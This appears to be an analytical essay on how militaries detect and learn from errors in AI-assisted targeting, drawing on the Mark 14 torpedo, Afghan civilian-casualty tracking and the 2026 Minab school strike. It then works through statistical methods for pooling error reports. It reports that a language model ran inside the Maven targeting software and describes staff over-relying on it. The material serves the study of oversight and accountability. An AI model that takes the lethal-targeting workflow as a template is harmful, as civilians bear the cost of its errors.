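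Because each correction exposed the next fault, a successful correction could easily look like a failure. Sinkings did not rise dramatically after crews corrected the depth, and someone judging by sinkings alone might have concluded that depth had never been the problem. Similarly, wrong strikes may continue after a headquarters replaces an outdated no-strike list because the image classifier is also at fault. Testing each part separately, as Lockwood did, would show whether the first correction had worked.

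### Four obstacles to learning

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for similar failures in the US nuclear forces. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories of accidents. One is that well-run organisations can make dangerous technology very safe. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that complex, tightly linked systems will sooner or later have serious accidents. Sagan's evidence mostly supported Perrow, partly because organisations learn poorly from near misses. He identifies four obstacles to learning, which affect different steps in a report's route.

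The first step is to establish what happened, but the feedback is often ambiguous. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile launch from Cuba. They were confused because a test tape simulating such a launch was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, US warning displays again showed test data as a real attack. American submariners had trouble even telling which ships they had sunk. The Navy credited them with 211 sinkings in 1942, but Defense Media Network says that Japanese records examined after the war supported only 109. Overcounting of this kind gives a force less reason to look for faults in its weapons.

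People who expect blame have reason to leave things out of their reports. Cox writes that nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder was faulty asked to disable it, and that their superiors refused. Some captains disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each one. If they also hid that they had disabled it, anyone using their reports to judge the exploder would have included shots fired with it disabled.

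Politics matters most once a report reaches the people who can decide what it means. Sagan argues that powerful members of an organisation tend to explain accidents in ways that protect their own interests, often by blaming the operators. The Bureau's inspection at Pearl Harbor looks like an example. *Torpedoes* denies that the Bureau was covering up past errors and blames the Bureau's misplaced confidence in its own work. The motive matters in deciding whether someone deserves punishment, but in either case the crews' reports went to someone who had already decided that the torpedo worked. For AI-assisted targeting, it would therefore help if the person who decides whether a report describes operator error did not work for the office that bought the software.

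Finally, secrecy limits who can compare reports and who receives the result. The Navy kept the magnetic exploder so secret that most crews did not know it existed before the summer of 1941. Torpedoes carried a dummy version in peacetime, and even the workers who made the real one had only a vague idea of its purpose. The secrecy did little to protect the idea, since Britain, Germany and Italy developed magnetic exploders of their own, and it meant that thousands of practice shots never tested the device. AI targeting has a similar problem if the engineers who could recognise a fault are not cleared to see the strikes in which it appeared.

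None of the incidents Sagan studied led to an accidental nuclear war, so a critic can say that the safeguards worked. He also looked for failures to learn, which makes it hard to know how often organisations succeeded. *Damn the torpedoes*, a thesis on the Mark 14 that also draws on Perrow, goes further and argues that the naval command's denial of the problem was inevitable. That seems too strong, because Lockwood, who belonged to the same navy, took the complaints seriously and bought a net to test the torpedoes.

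### Tracking civilian casualties in Afghanistan

In 2008 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell at its Kabul headquarters to combine reports from different units. The cell recorded when and where each incident happened, how many civilians were killed or injured, who was responsible, and the kind of action involved, such as an air strike or a checkpoint shooting. In 2011 the force created a larger Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, which was also supposed to study the causes and advise commanders on prevention.

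These records showed which kinds of incident recurred, notably air attacks and checkpoint shootings. Lewis found that misidentification was a common cause of both. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the whole force, could tell troops in March 2010 that they had shot "an amazing number of people" at checkpoints and that, to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat.

Headquarters sent the lessons back to the units as directives. In July 2009 McChrystal restricted air strikes on homes and told commanders to consider breaking off a fight instead of bombing a house that might contain civilians. In 2010 the force revised its guidance on checkpoints and convoys. That August, General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, issued his own version of the 2009 directive.

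Civilian deaths from air attacks by international and Afghan government forces fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, according to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan. The tracking cell was unlikely to have caused most of this drop. Reliable figures had only just become available when McChrystal issued his first directive, and he had a more immediate reason to act, since an air strike in Farah province in May 2009 had killed dozens of civilians and caused an outcry. The number of ground troops was also rising quickly, which changed how and where the force fought. In 2011, the year the mitigation team began, the UN counted 187 civilian deaths from air attacks, slightly more than the year before.

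The directives applied to the whole country, so no units continued under the old rules for comparison. The force's own figures also omitted harm that its aerial assessments had missed. The tracking cell more clearly deserves credit for what happened after the first directive, because commanders used its figures on checkpoint shootings to decide where to act next. Without those figures, the headquarters might have taken the fall in air casualties as proof that it had solved the problem.

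### Air traffic control

Air traffic control has regular channels for sending reports up to the people who design the software and for sending changes back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as one of four examples of how people can oversee AI. The software predicts the paths of aircraft, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to resolve them. A controller can accept, change or override a recommendation, and controllers and supervisors can switch off a faulty function. The system records every action a controller takes, including voice communications.

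Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the first, controllers and shift supervisors deal with problems as they happen. In the second, a group of experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers looks for recurring errors. In the third, compliance staff check that the organisation follows its own rules and the regulator's, and can order a correction or suspend a system.

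Suppose the software underestimates the wind and a controller in one sector overrides its prediction. The supervisor asks controllers in other sectors whether they have seen the same problem. If they have, safety engineers replay the incidents, look for the cause and turn the controllers' complaint into a technical description for the developer. The developer can check the wind estimate behind each prediction and see whether controllers rejected similar predictions. A changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it in practice. Managers and designers then tell supervisors and controllers what has changed.

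This route avoids several of the Mark 14's problems. Developers get the original data along with the summary, and they see errors that caused no accident, because the organisation logs those too. The supervisors who compare sectors have worked as controllers themselves. Trend reviews happen weekly or monthly, so they do not depend on someone becoming alarmed enough to ask for one.

But Gaube and colleagues describe how the parts should fit together, based on a template they filled in. They did not measure how many errors the arrangement catches or how quickly. Controllers can also watch on radar where an aircraft goes and ask its pilot, so a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious, whereas a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building.

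In a war, a headquarters also could not wait for several weeks of simulation before acting on a known fault. It would need to restrict the software before finishing the tests, much as the Navy told crews to allow for the 10-foot error before it knew the cause. The headquarters would also need to check that the change had reached every unit and every database that still held the old information, which did not happen before the strike on the school at Minab.

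## A warning that never reached the target database: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were responsible and had used outdated target data, according to The New York Times (2026). An American intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, where the building remained listed as a military site.

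The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November 2026, so the public account depends on unnamed officials, satellite images and outside researchers. Several news organisations have reported the 2019 note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times story about it, The New Indian Express relays Bloomberg's reconstruction, and a US official gave AP a similar account. These reports may not be independent, since the same few officials could have spoken to all the news organisations.

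### From military compound to school

The school building was once part of a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard, whose navy still used the neighboring buildings. An analysis of satellite images in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015. Images reviewed by the New York Times show that watchtowers near the building were removed, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which retells a CNN report, describes images from before and after the change.

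| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | Harici |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide them | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in an unconnected tool | The Decoder |
| Later | Staff review the building several times, but nobody updates the official record | The Decoder |
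| December 2025 | A satellite image shows dozens of children in the schoolyard | Harici |
| February 2026 | Staff have days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets | The New Indian Express |
| 28 February 2026 | US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and missiles strike the school | The New Indian Express |

Accounts differ on what the analyst noticed. Bloomberg reported that the analyst identified some of the changes at the site, while the official who spoke to AP said that one analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because identifying a school should have been enough to take the building off any target list, while a change such as a new wall would have been a reason to look again. In both accounts, the analyst wrote down the information, but it went no further.

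The school's existence was public information. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base, and others came from local families. Legal experts told the Washington Post that being next to a base, or even inside it, does not make a school a legitimate target.

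### How many people died

There are several counts of the dead. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* gives CNN's figure, which comes from Iranian state media. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's figure. Airwars spent months checking names against public sources.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
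|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, cited by the Washington Post in March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, up to 168 in all | 123 identified by name |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |

AP reports that state media first put the death toll at about 150 and soon afterwards at 168. The claim of 168 dead children may therefore have begun when someone mistook the total for the number of children. Airwars' figures are the easiest to check because they list each victim by name. They include 26 school staff and five parents who each also lost at least one child.

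The uncertainty has lasted because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared retribution if they spoke. A Minab resident told AP that the local hospital had counted at least 108 bodies by that evening and that its doctors thought the count was too low.

### The databases

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab building was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command, which ran the war. The record may clearly list the responsible agency, but if someone who knows the system has to guess, an analyst who spots a change may not know whom to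 tell.

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s, is at the centre of this arrangement. People still enter much of its information by hand, so a site's label can stay wrong until someone corrects it. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Decoder notes that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

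A connection that showed the 2019 note to anyone who opened the building's record would probably have been enough, even if it didn't delete the target automatically. Instead, according to the New York Times, the DIA passed the false label to Central Command, where officers used the data to create coordinates for the strike. Even afterwards, people familiar with the strike disagreed about what the military had thought it was hitting. One told the Washington Post that the building was on file as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

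The databases did contain a more general warning. MIDB and MARS both marked old records as needing an update before use, and a senior officer had to approve each target for the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and had not reached every fixed site before the attack. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

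The analyst's observation therefore never reached the commanders, but the warning about old data did. That warning showed only that the record was old, not that children were now using the building. If it appeared on hundreds of records, it would not have helped the commanders distinguish the school from a radar station that had stood in the same place for twenty years. They would have had to recheck every marked site or drop some from the opening attack. But fixed sites are the easiest to recheck, because a recent satellite image will often show what has changed. A December image of the school showed children playing in the yard.

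### What target vetting would have checked

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A lawyer can approve a strike on a naval facility without discovering that it has become a school, an error that vetting is supposed to catch. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started formal vetting.

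Other checks could have caught the mistake. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images to find changes. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A reviewer who did not have a current image next to the old one would have had little reason to request a comparison.

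The no-strike list might also have protected the school, but Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. No one from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

According to Bloomberg, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handled the proposed target, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. The value of these checks depends on whether the reviewers used different evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers would catch a wrong label nine times in ten by looking at a fresh image. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5 = 0.00001). If all five instead relied on the same outdated record, they would miss it every time, and each approval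 would make the next reviewer more confident.

The high confidence that Bloomberg reported is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the databases displayed warnings about old data. Both reports could be true if commanders bypassed the warning early on and later reviewers saw only an approved target, without the warning that would have been their best reason to check it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

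### The dispute over Maven

Public accounts disagree on how far Maven, the US military's main targeting software, contributed to the strike. During planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets and only helps to identify points of interest.

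It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

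Former military officials told Albergotti in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said the people who compile target lists failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry also told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause.

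This argument is strong on the origin of the error. The wall and entrances were in place by early 2016, and the Pentagon did not start Project Maven until 2017, so the record became outdated before the software existed. The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is weaker. The US military had an AI-enabled system that combined satellite images with other intelligence, and the school still stayed on the target list. Perhaps nobody had used the software to compare the images, but in that case its ability to do so could not have prevented the mistake.

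Bloomberg later reported Pentagon investigators' findings on why nobody caught the error. According to Hindustan Times' summary of that report, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was automation bias. A reviewer may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the record is sound when Maven has not tested it.

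Palantir, which develops Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. This is compatible with what the investigators reportedly found, because staff may have expected Maven to make a check it was never designed to make. In that case, the software would have worked as intended, but its users would have made a systematic error that could recur with every outdated record.

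The remedy depends on the cause. If the only problem was one bad record, someone can correct it. If staff at several headquarters also thought Maven was checking the age of intelligence, they need to hear that it was not, even if they have never had a bad strike. Maven's logs could help settle the question if they show whether the software proposed the building, whether it displayed the age warning, and whether anyone opened a recent image of the site. Training materials could show whether anyone had told users what the software did not check.

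### What the military learned, and when

US officials soon learned that the missiles had hit the wrong building. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The official who spoke to AP said the military knew it had struck nearby but needed time to verify that a school had been hit. A source told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. This was far faster than in many of the Iraq and Syria cases, partly because videos and news reports made the deaths in Minab impossible to overlook.

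Cohen's sources say that the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which covered what the strike had hit and how badly, ended within a week. In a third stage, analysts (usually from the DIA) review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. This stage almost always follows a notable strike, but no one had ordered it by early July. The sources also say that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it while US forces were still striking Iran.

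A US official gave CNN a different explanation, that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because this strike needed a thorough inquiry by people with no part in it. The failures went back years and involved many possible missteps, which also took time to examine. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead together. That seems right in principle, since the US Air Force regularly runs separate safety and legal inquiries into the same crash. Even if independence required a new team, that doesn't explain why commanders planning further strikes could not have received a short warning about old records.

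CNN's sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said leaders did not want a repeat, though this is one person's interpretation of their motives. Trump had also publicly blamed Iran for the school strike in March, and the New York Times reported that officials who had seen the evidence against the United States were uneasy. An analyst in that position might well hesitate to put the finding in writing.

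The formal investigation had begun by 11 March, and Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that it would take months. The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

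In mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries this account and a Pentagon official's statement that the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after completion for sending it to the armed services committee, so the Pentagon could delay by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

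On 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian-language article that draws on The Atlantic. The Army did brief families in mid-November on another inquiry from the same war, into an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Meanwhile, a UN fact-finding mission had reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime.

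### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report's release. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's September reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

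These changes address the right problem, because a search of business listings or a comparison of satellite images would probably have raised a question about the Minab school. Central Command could test the new tools by running them on the target records as they stood in early February 2026, to see whether they flag the school and how many other sites they flag. If they flagged half the list, staff under pressure might bypass these warnings, as commanders reportedly bypassed the old ones.

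But Maven still can't correct the official databases. Suppose it now flags a military warehouse that has become a clinic, and an officer removes the clinic from that day's strike list. Unless someone also changes the official record, the next headquarters to use it will still see the building listed as a warehouse. The officer's correction would stay in Maven, much as the analyst's stayed in the unconnected tool in 2019. Every flag therefore needs a named person who must either update the official record or explain why it is right. The analyst who raised the flag should be able to see the answer.

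The new tools could also make staff rely more on Maven. In February, staff were reportedly wrong to expect it to catch old intelligence. With the new tools it would catch some, which could make staff less likely to look for the cases it misses. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs as early as 2017. More software may not help if there are too few people to act on what it finds.

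### Other outdated records

The Minab strike doesn't tell us how often US targeting goes wrong. Dividing one school by the 1,000 or more targets of the first day to get an error rate below 0.1 percent assumes that every other target was correct. A strike on an empty warehouse that had stopped storing weapons years earlier would have attracted little attention. We also can't infer from one terrible mistake that a large share of the targets were wrong.

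Other records probably contain the same kind of fault. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Old maps contributed to the error, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much work to cover. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. The analysts who had not updated the record for the base in Minab had also put off work on other fixed sites in Iran.

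The military could estimate how common such records are without waiting for another strike. For illustration, if staff compared a random sample of 200 old records with current images and found that six sites had changed to civilian use, this would suggest a rate of about 3 percent among records of that age. Staff could also search the unconnected databases for analysts' notes that contradict the official record. Such a search would have found the 2019 note, and it might find similar notes about buildings that have not been bombed.

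## How many reports it takes to see a pattern

The Minab strike was terrible enough to expose an outdated record by itself. When a systematic error causes only smaller incidents, a headquarters needs enough reports to tell a real rise in mistakes from bad luck.

Suppose 20 platoons use the same targeting software and each carries out 50 engagements in 30 days, for a total of 1,000. Normally the software leads them to misidentify the target in 1 percent of engagements, but a fault raises this to 3 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real rates could be much higher or lower.

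### One platoon and twenty

A platoon averages half an error a month under normal conditions and one and a half with the fault. Actual counts vary around these averages. If errors are rare and independent of one another, the counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k errors is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average.

A platoon commander who raised the alarm at two errors would do so in about 9 percent of normal months, which is too often. Waiting for three errors reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1.4 percent (1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.014). But even with the fault, only 19 percent of platoons will have three or more errors in the month. The commanders of the other 81 percent will see nothing unusual.

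| Who counts | Average errors counted, normal | Average errors counted, with the fault | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platoon | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 19% |
| All 20, every error reported | 10 | 30 | 18 | 1.4% | 99% |
| All 20, 30% of errors reported | 3 | 9 | 8 | 1.2% | 68% |

Pooling works because the number of errors a fault adds grows faster than the random variation as more platoons are included. The typical variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average. For one platoon in a normal month, that is about 0.7 errors, and the fault adds only one. For all 20 platoons, it is about 3.2, and the fault adds 20. This arithmetic underlies Kwik's view that consolidated reports would have revealed the problem in his invented Drone case.

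Leaving each platoon to raise its own alarm is a poor substitute for pooling their reports. In a normal month, there is a 25 percent chance that at least one of the 20 platoons will raise a false alarm. In a month when the software is faulty, about four will raise an alarm, so a headquarters that polled its commanders would hear from most of them that the software was fine. Someone who counted the alarms could work out that four was too many for a normal month, but counting them is a form of pooling reports.

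Under-reporting removes much of this advantage. If officers report only 30 percent of errors, a headquarters that knows this can lower its alarm threshold to eight reports and detect the fault about two times in three. If it assumes that every error is reported and leaves the threshold at 18, its chance of detecting the fault is about 0.5 percent, far worse than a single platoon's.

A rate of 30 percent isn't especially pessimistic. In the 2017 battle of Raqqa, the official count of civilian deaths was about a quarter of the outside count, though the two used different standards of proof. Automatic monitoring also leaves gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A misidentified person is probably harder for a monitor to detect than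 a failing cloud service.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that pooling reports also requires everyone to use the same categories. If half the platoons file misidentifications under "weapon malfunction", those errors will be missing from the count of misidentifications.

### Looking every day

Waiting until day 30 to count the reports wastes time, because a run of errors in the first week might be enough evidence. But a headquarters that checks every day has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it raises the alarm whenever the platoons have three errors on the same day. The chance of a false alarm is only 0.5 percent on any normal day, but about 13 percent over 30 normal days. Even the month-end test with its alarm at 18 would give at least one false alarm in about 16 percent of normal years.

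A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War. Medlin, Dennis and colleagues, in a review for the US Defense Department, trace its origin to the department's own wartime ballistics testing and find that recent defence testing has made too little use of it. Wald's test keeps a running score:

score = n ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0)t

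Here n is the number of errors so far, t is the number of days, r0 is the normal number of errors per day and r1 is the number per day with the fault. For the 20 platoons together, r0 is one-third and r1 is 1. Each error therefore adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score, and each day subtracts about 0.67. A high score means the fault explains the reports better than chance does.

The headquarters chooses in advance what rates of false alarms and misses it will accept. With 1 percent false alarms and 10 percent misses, it raises the alarm when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5, and concludes that there is no fault when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.3. Six errors in the first three days would trigger an alarm, since 6 × 1.10 − 3 × 0.67 is about 4.6. Three and a half days without an error would end the test with a finding of no fault.

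If the fault exists, the score rises by an average of 0.432 a day (1.099 − 0.667). It ends at the alarm level of 4.5 in 90 percent of cases and at −2.3 in the rest, for an average of 3.82, so the expected time is about 9 days (3.82 ÷ 0.432). A single platoon gathers evidence at one-twentieth of the speed and would need about 177 days. With pooled reports but only 30 percent reporting, the expected time is about 29 days. In practice, all three times would be about a tenth longer, because the last error usually takes the score past the alarm level instead of exactly to it.

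Vaccine monitoring already works in roughly this way. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva (2015) describe a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that receives electronic health record data every week and uses a sequential test to look for harm from new vaccines. They warn that Wald's original test is very sensitive to how large an increase the user expects. In the platoon example, if the fault raised the error rate to 2 percent instead of 3, the test would wrongly give an all-clear slightly more than half the time.

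The vaccine project therefore uses a modified test that compares the normal rate with whatever higher rate best fits the reports, so no one has to guess the faulty rate. If μ is the number of errors expected by now under normal conditions and c is the number reported, the score is (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ). Nine errors in nine days, when the headquarters expected three, give a score of about 3.9.

Kulldorff and Silva calculated alarm levels for this test and how long it takes to detect an increase. Converted to the platoons' normal rate of one error every three days, their results show that the test would detect a tripled error rate after about 8 days on average, with up to 60 days of monitoring and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A doubled rate would take about 20 days to detect, and the test would miss it 6 percent of the time.

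Those figures assume that the alarm can't sound before the third error. Without this rule, one error in the first 40 minutes or so would be enough to trigger it. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a minimum of between three and six events often makes detection both faster and more powerful. Ruling out very early alarms allows a lower alarm level later without increasing the total number of false alarms.

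### Finding what the errors have in common

An alarm shows that errors have increased, but not which ones. An average error rate of 3 percent could come from a rate of 41 percent in one kind of engagement, which makes up one in twenty, and the usual 1 percent in the rest. The headquarters could stop these errors by withdrawing the software from every unit, or by finding that kind of engagement and addressing the problem there.

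Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports that patients became ill after taking a drug, and want to know which illnesses are reported unusually often with which drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori et al., 2024) explains the use of the proportional reporting ratio as a first screen. Suppose the 20 platoons have sent 30 reports of misidentification, units elsewhere with the same software have sent 100, and someone sorts the reports by whether the victim wore patterned clothing.

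| Source of reports | Patterned clothing | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 platoons | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Units elsewhere | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The ratio is (18/30) / (20/100), or 3, so patterned clothing appears in the platoons' reports three times as often as in everyone else's. A common rule treats a result as worth investigating if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chi-square, a measure of how far the table departs from chance, is at least 4. Here chi-square is about 16, so the result passes easily. The ratio's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.9.

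The ratio doesn't prove that clothing caused the errors or measure how likely the software is to misidentify someone wearing it. A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, is 6 for the same table, which is a good reason not to read either number as a risk. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that reports of side effects leave out everyone who took the drug and stayed well. Reports of misidentification similarly leave out everyone the software identified correctly.

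The missing information could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the software's logs show that people in patterned clothing were involved in 50 of the platoons' 1,000 engagements. The software was then wrong in 18 of those 50 engagements, or 36 percent, and in 12 of the other 950, or 1.3 percent. That would be strong evidence that the software has a problem with patterned clothing. But if the logs show 600 engagements with patterned clothing, the error rate is 3 percent with it (18 of 600) and 3 percent without it (12 of 400). The clothing would then have nothing to do with the errors, and would appear in so many reports only because it is popular in the region.

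A low ratio can also mislead. If a warning about glare prompted the platoons to send 60 more reports that mentioned glare but not clothing, patterned clothing would appear in 18 of 90 reports. The ratio would fall from 3 to 1, even though the clothing errors had not changed. Cutroneo and colleagues call this effect masking. The ratio would also be low if the same clothing confused the software everywhere, because units elsewhere would report it just as often.

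So the ratio is mainly useful for deciding which reports a person should read first. In drug safety, researchers check too few of the signals that this kind of analysis produces. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that they had not verified the vast majority.

### When the assumptions fail

The platoon example assumes that the headquarters knows how many engagements there were. If the platoons fought 1,500 engagements but the headquarters thought they had fought 1,000, a normal month would produce 15 errors on average instead of 10, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 1.4 to 25 percent. Recording a normal error rate of 1.5 percent as 1 percent would have the same effect. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) adapts the vaccine test to biased baselines, but the method still requires a way to measure the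 bias.

Outsiders don't know how many real strikes have been AI-assisted. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Project Maven's algorithms remains classified. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The attack that followed killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, so for seven years an outside researcher counting errors in AI-assisted strikes would have had no reason to include this one.

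Errors may also come in clusters. If the software misidentifies three people in one car, or a platoon has three errors on a night of bad video, the reports aren't independent. If errors always came in threes but still averaged 10 in a normal month, the chance of reaching 18 would be about 12 percent. Counting each car or each night once would solve this problem, but it could hide a fault that really had occurred three times. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many.

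Software updates pose a different problem because they can introduce a fault long after monitoring began. If nobody ended Wald's test at −2.3, the score would fall to about −18 after 60 normal days. If an update then introduced the fault, the score would take about 42 days to return to zero. The usual remedy, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is never to let the score fall below zero. A test that never ends will eventually give a false alarm, so its users choose an average time between false alarms instead of a single false-alarm rate.

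Analysts can also start a new count with each version, which makes sense when updates are rare. But if the developer releases a new version every week, a fault that takes nine days to detect may never produce enough reports about any one version. Analysts would then have to combine reports on the versions that share the suspect part, and they would need to know what each update changed.

Publicity can increase reports as much as a real fault does. Suppose officers normally report 30 percent of errors, and news of a terrible strike raises this to 90 percent while the software stays the same. The average number of reports triples from three to nine. If eight reports trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 68 percent, the same as the chance of detecting the real fault. Analysts can't tell from the count alone whether errors or reporting increased. It may help to compare reports from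 before and after the news, or to look at when the errors happened instead of when officers reported them. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent research finds publicity a smaller problem in drug safety than people used to think, but one wartime scandal might affect reporting in every unit at once.

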